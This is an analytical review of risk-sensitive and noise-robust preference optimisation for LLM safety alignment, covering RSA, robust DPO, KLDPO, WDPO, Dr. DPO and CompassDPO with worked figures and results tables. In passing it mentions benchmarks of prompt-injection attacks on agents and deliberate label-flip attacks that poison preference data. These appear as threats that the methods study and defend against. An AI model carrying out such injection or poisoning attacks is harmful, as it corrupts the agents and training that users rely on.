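The first tests, like most work on expected cost, used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF. Training updated small matrices added to a compressed model, with three passes over the data and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The baselines were DPO, Ra-DPO, SACPO and three public Safe RLHF models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged answers to the same 129 harmless and 83 dangerous prompts that Wachi and colleagues used.

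In the plotted win rates, RSA offered the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its harmlessness scores also varied less within each type of harm, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that it suppresses rare, severe failures. But the dangerous prompts cover at least seven types of harm, with an average of a dozen or fewer prompts per type. That is too few to show much about failures that occur once in a thousand answers.

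Some of RSA's lead may come from weak baselines, since P-SACPO's sample answers often end in loops. One reply to a request about plagiarism ends by repeating the same grammar exercise, and another ends by repeating hashtags. RSA's printed samples don't loop, which is an advantage for users, but a judge may mark looping text down for reasons unrelated to safety. RSA(P) wasn't always firm. When asked how to smuggle goods, it warned against the idea but then described in general terms what smuggling involves for someone "determined to do so".

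The paper also maps the models' outputs in two dimensions using t-SNE, and RSA separates responses to helpful and harmful prompts most clearly. This is weak evidence because t-SNE can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups.

The second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions in 27 risk scenarios. The results below are for injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Recall is the share of unsafe interactions that the model flagged. Specificity is the share of safe interactions that it did not flag, and F1 combines recall with the share of flagged interactions that were unsafe.

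| Method | F1 (%) | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0 | 64.0 | 39.7 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0 | 71.5 | 34.1 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3 | 72.5 | 36.5 |
| SACPO | 62.5 | 83.0 | 22.9 |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7 | 91.0 | 30.8 |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8 | 81.0 | 49.1 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe interactions. On such a set, a model that labeled everything unsafe would have an F1 of 65.1%, better than SACPO and not far below RSA. The average of recall and specificity is more informative, since guessing gives 50%. This average is 52% before training, 53% for SACPO, 61% for RSA with the entropic measure and 65% for RSA with CVaR. So the CVaR version learned to tell safe from unsafe interactions somewhat better, while SACPO mostly learned to label more interactions unsafe.

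This tests whether the model recognises danger in someone else's conversation, not how often the model itself produces a severe answer. Neither test reports the CVaR of cost, which RSA is designed to control.

RSA's experiments also retest Ra-DPO on a new model and new data. But largely the same researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

### Controlling the tail outside the DPO loss

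A method that samples from the policy during training can apply a risk measure to the responses it samples. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed RA-RLHF, which adds a static risk measure to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for ignoring how a response unfolds token by token. For rare harm, however, the whole response is usually the right unit, because the harm to a reader comes from the finished instructions rather than from one token. The drawback is that developers again need sampling and a scorer.

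HC-RLHF uses a *high-confidence constraint*, which requires an upper confidence bound on the average cost, not just the estimate, to lie below the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 responses from each of the two models at the start of this section, and the observed frequencies match the true ones. With a normal approximation, the 95% upper bound is 0.116 for the model with frequent mild harm and 0.152 for the one with rare severe harm. A limit of 0.13 would accept the first and reject the second. The second is rejected only because its average cost is estimated less precisely. With a million responses, both bounds would be close to 0.1 and both models would pass.

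RAD instead uses a *stochastic dominance constraint*, which compares whole distributions of cost. In its basic form, it requires that for every threshold t, the policy exceeds cost t no more often than a benchmark such as the reference model does. A policy that meets this constraint is at least as good as the benchmark on the mean, on CVaR for every q and on the entropic measure for every μ, so nobody has to choose among these measures in advance. If the model with frequent mild harm is the benchmark, the one with rare severe harm fails, because 1% of its responses cost more than 5 and none of the benchmark's do. The guarantee is relative, so if the benchmark gives a catastrophic answer once in a thousand responses, the policy may do so too.

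### How few severe examples are too few

All three approaches need data on the policy's harmful responses, and severe ones are scarce by definition. The model with a cost of 10 in 1% of responses has a true CVaR of 10 over the worst 1%. In a sample of 100 responses, the worst 1% is a single response, and 37% of such samples contain no severe response, which makes the estimate 0. With 1,000 responses, the estimate averages about 8.8. Small samples underestimate the tail risk on average because having too few severe responses lowers the estimate, while having too many can't raise it above 10.

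If one response in 100,000 is catastrophic, a dataset of 27,000 responses has a 76% chance of containing none. Changing the risk measure wouldn't help in that case, because CVaR and the entropic measure can only reweight outcomes in the data. In testing, it takes about 30,000 harmless responses in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The RSA tests used 83 prompts, so even if every answer had been safe, they could only have shown with the same confidence that the rate was below about 3.5%.

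Developers can collect severe examples by writing prompts that provoke them. This gives the policy something to learn from, but the resulting data no longer reflect how often such prompts occur in real use. To estimate a CVaR, developers must then weight each example by its frequency in real use relative to its frequency in the test set, and nobody knows well how often rare attacks occur in real use.

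CVaR also depends on whether a weapon recipe is assigned 10 times or 1,000 times the cost of an insult, and a safe/unsafe label doesn't record that. A cost model can estimate these costs, but it learns from comparisons, and once one response is clearly worse, a larger cost difference hardly changes the probability that annotators label it as worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they do so in 99.3% of comparisons when the costs differ by 5 and in 99.995% when they differ by 10, so distinguishing the two differences takes hundreds of labels on similar pairs. The learned costs are therefore least reliable for the most harmful responses, which a tail measure weights most.

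## Guarding against wrong or shifting preference labels

Suppose one response has a reward 1 point above another's, so 73 in 100 labellers should prefer it. If errors reverse 20% of the labels at random, only 64 in 100 will favour the better response. A dataset can also mislead without any errors. If all the labellers come from one country, the 73% figure may not hold for users elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the literature into corrections for flipped labels and protection against a change in the distribution of the data.

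Collecting more labels of the same kind solves neither problem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the share of wrong labels doesn't shrink as a dataset grows, and a larger sample of one population still describes only that population.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same probability ε < 1/2 of being reversed. The DPO loss is L(w,l) = −log σ(m) with the correct label and L(l,w) = −log σ(−m) with the responses swapped. Plain DPO on the noisy data minimises the weighted average (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w).

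The remedy is to train on a combination of both losses whose average over the flips equals L(w,l). Give the loss for the recorded label a coefficient a and the loss for the opposite label a coefficient b. The average then has the right value if

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1

εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives the *robust DPO* (rDPO) loss:

L_rDPO = ((1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)) / (1 − 2ε)

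The symbols w and l now refer to the recorded label. For ε = 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, a correct label gives a DPO loss of 0.474 as recorded and 0.974 when flipped, and the corrected loss is 0.307. If the label is wrong, the corrected loss is 1.141. With four correct labels for every wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.474, the same as the DPO loss on clean data.

Swapping the responses always adds m to the DPO loss, so the correction subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε) from it. This raises each pair's gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, the weight never falls below one third, whereas plain DPO's approaches zero as m grows. Mislabelled pairs get the same increase, so robust DPO relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

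An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), does the opposite. It adds εm to the loss, which lowers the weight to σ(−m) − ε. A pair with a single label then has a finite target margin, as in IPO. At ε = 0.2, this target is 1.39. But cDPO doesn't correct for the flipped labels. In the opening example, plain DPO on the flipped labels settles at a margin of 0.57 instead of 1, and cDPO settles even lower, at 0.34.

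### What a wrong flip rate does

If a share q of the labels favour a response and the developer assumes a flip rate of ε′, the robust loss is lowest at the margin m where σ(m) = (q − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′). The table applies this to the opening example, where the true margin is 1 and the true flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
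| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | No finite value |

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Once the assumed rate ε′ reaches the share of labels on the losing side, 36% here, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. This happens at a lower ε′ when preferences are clearer. For a true reward difference of 3, only 23% of the labels are on the losing side, so an assumed rate of 0.3 is too high.

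A pair with a single label has no opposing label, so any positive ε′ makes its robust DPO loss unbounded below. Plain DPO pushes the pair's two responses apart less as the margin between them grows, but robust DPO keeps pushing with at least a constant minimum strength, much as the unweighted loss does. Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs rule out an unbounded loss by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. In practice, if a network treats similar pairs alike, correct labels on some can offset wrong labels on others.

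The guarantee for robust DPO also assumes that the label-flip rate ε is known. With good coverage and simple log-linear policies, robust DPO then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews with GPT-2-large, after deliberately reversing 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, the average true reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The researchers had first discarded pairs with nearly equal rewards, so almost all the remaining noise was of the kind robust DPO is designed for.

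The flip rate in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data is unknown, so the robust DPO experiments tested four values from 0.1 to 0.4 and used 0.1 because it ordered the most test pairs correctly. This is reasonable if the errors in the test labels are also random flips, which pull every model's accuracy towards 50% without changing the expected ranking. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO raised the win rate by 51.2% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

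### Flips that follow a pattern

Real labeling errors probably cluster on difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) lets the probability that a label is flipped vary from pair to pair and estimates it from features of the pair. Its method, FA-DPO, is consistent only if its model of this probability is correct, according to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*.

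For safety, mislabelling is most worrying when an unsafe answer sounds responsible. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs but 60% of the pairs with such an answer. In those pairs, only 40% of labels favour the safe response, and a correction that assumes an error rate of ε = 0.1 everywhere lowers that estimate to 37.5%, making the error worse. An attacker can also deliberately flip the labels of the pairs that matter most. To counter this, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or down-weights the pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most.

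### Training for the worst nearby population

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address preferences that differ by region, demographic group or period. They don't assume that any label is wrong. Their policy minimises the DPO loss on the worst distribution P within a distance ρ of the training data:

min over π of [max over P of E_P[L]], with distance(P, data) ≤ ρ

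The two methods differ in the distance they use. KLDPO uses KL divergence, so P can reweight the examples in the data but can't add new ones. KLDPO can therefore give more weight to a group that supplied 5% of the labels, but it can't protect a group that supplied none.

To find the worst P, replace the limit ρ with a price τ on divergence. The imaginary opponent then maximises E_P[L] − τ KL(P || data). This has the form of the RLHF objective, with pairs in place of responses, loss in place of reward and τ in place of β. The solution therefore has the familiar exponential form:

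weight of pair i ∝ exp(L_i/τ)

For two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and τ = 1, the exponentials are 1.22 and 3.32, and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. KLDPO minimises the entropic risk measure of the loss. A smaller τ makes the opponent stronger. At τ = 0.005, one of the values used in the experiments, a pair gets about 500 million times the weight of another pair whose loss is 0.1 lower.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, where the cost depends on how far apart the examples are. P can therefore contain slightly altered examples that appear nowhere in the data. Solving this exactly is impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

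L_DPO + ρ √(E‖∇_z L‖²)

This gradient is with respect to the training example z, not the policy's parameters, so the penalty is large when a small change to an example would change its loss a lot.

In theory, both methods need more data than DPO. Their proven error bound for the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times as many for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

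### How WDPO and KLDPO performed

The most direct test used GPT-2 and a classifier that scored text for emotions. The training preferences combined fear and anger, with most of the weight on fear, and the weight gradually moved to anger during evaluation. DPO did best when the evaluation matched its training and got much worse as the preferences shifted. WDPO and KLDPO remained stable across the range.

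In a second test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs of objectives from a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. They then scored the policies on five objectives, three of which were not used in training, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

In the third test, training used the same reward model's overall score, and evaluation used the public benchmarks IFEval (instruction following), MATH (mathematics) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning).

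| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's gains on instruction following and mathematics are large, but they are little evidence of how it would perform across different populations, because a maths problem has the same answer everywhere. The larger DPO model's very low MATH score suggests that DPO damaged it, so KLDPO's advantage may come partly from doing less damage. The shifts in the other two tests came from changing a formula, not from real groups of people, and none of the tests measured harm.

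### When a high loss has two explanations

After some training, a high loss on a pair means that its label contradicts what the policy learned from the rest of the data. The labeller may have made a mistake, or may belong to a small group that recognises a coded threat where most annotators see an ordinary phrase, and the two cannot be distinguished by loss alone.

Suppose 90% of pairs have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 1.2. With τ = 1, KLDPO raises the high-loss pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to 23%. This is the intended protection if those pairs come from a neglected group, but if they are mislabelled, it more than doubles the influence of the errors.

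Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also goes by the name of distributionally robust optimisation, but it targets mislabelled pairs. Its loss is

−β′ log E[exp(−L/β′)]

This weights each pair by exp(−L/β′), so with β′ = 1 the losses of 0.2 and 1.2 receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the reverse of KLDPO's. In the example above, the high-loss pairs' share of the total weight drops from 10% to 4%. The formula picks the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood, which is the most favourable one for the policy, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against the worst case.

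These weights multiply DPO's own weight, σ(−m). The table gives each pair's combined gradient weight relative to that of a pair with margin 0.

| Method | Margin −3 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Plain DPO gives more weight to pairs that contradict the policy, and *ROPO* (2024) warns that this may amplify noise. KLDPO favours these pairs much more strongly.

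Down-weighting those pairs works only if the errors have no pattern that the policy can learn. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on response length. When length-dependent flips affected at least 20% of labels, Dr. DPO performed worse than plain DPO, probably because the policy had learned the rule behind the flips, so the correct labels were the ones with high losses.

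Information from outside the loss can help distinguish random slips from real differences in values. If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can compare average losses by group. Random slips should raise all the averages by similar amounts, while a real difference in values raises one group's average. A separate reward model can also help. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), the version that used one was the most robust when 40% of the safety labels were flipped. However, a reward model trained mostly on majority preferences would repeat the majority's mistakes about a minority. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead limits the imaginary opponent, which can change the probability that one response beats the other but not how common each prompt is.

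### CompassDPO and unreliable safety labels

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) applies the down-weighting approach to safety training. Its motivation is that a few pairs can dominate a batch. If 10% of pairs have a margin of −2 and the rest have a margin of 2, that 10% contributes six times as much to the sum of squared gradients as the other 90% combined, assuming all margins are equally sensitive to the parameters.

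CompassDPO makes two changes to DPO and needs no reward model. After the first 30% of training, it selects the pairs with the most negative margins in each batch and gives each a mixing weight v between 0 and 1. Their loss becomes

(1 − v)L(w,l) + vL(l,w)

This is cDPO's formula with a separate flip rate v for each pair. It lowers the gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − v, where m is the pair's margin. When m = −2, v = 0.5 reduces the weight from 0.881 to 0.381, and v = 1 makes it −0.119, which reverses the label. The average v in a batch may not exceed 0.3. Liu and colleagues describe the mixing as soft and conservative, but this limit allows 19 complete reversals in a batch of 64.

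The second change limits high losses. CompassDPO takes the 70th percentile of the batch's losses as a threshold and moves each loss above it part of the way down to that threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, a loss moved all the way down no longer contributes a gradient of its own. In an ablation on Pythia-2.8B, this change improved results more than the mixing did. Discarding all the high-loss pairs made a model slightly safer but lowered general ability and increased refusals of harmless prompts, so many of those pairs were evidently useful.

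The main tests used the safety rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the percentage of Pythia-2.8B's responses that one of two automatic judges rated unsafe after the model was trained with some labels randomly flipped.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Robust DPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
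| Dr. DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

As added label flips rose from 0% to 30%, CompassDPO lost 9 points, DPO lost 12 and Dr. DPO lost 15. Most of CompassDPO's lead over DPO existed before any labels were flipped, so resistance to the added noise can't explain that part. The original rankings may contain many errors. The training set-up may also have held DPO back, since all methods shared one learning rate and a single pass through the data. On Llama-3-8B without added flips, the unsafe share was 37.9% for cDPO, 26.6% for DPO and 6.6% for robust DPO, the same order as the strength of their gradient weights. Dr. DPO reached 4.4% on that model, slightly better than CompassDPO's 4.5%.

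In a run on Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO treated the labels of 1,469 pairs as suspect and gave those pairs a mixing weight. Liu and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model, which also scored the rejected response higher in 1,328 of them. This supports the method's choices where the label was an accidental error, but less so where the policy and the reward model both misjudge the same cases, such as a rare kind of harm that few annotators recognise. There, CompassDPO would weaken or reverse the effect of a correct safety label because the policy hadn't yet learned it. The experiments don't measure how often that happens, because they flipped labels at random and included no minority of annotators with different but valid judgements.
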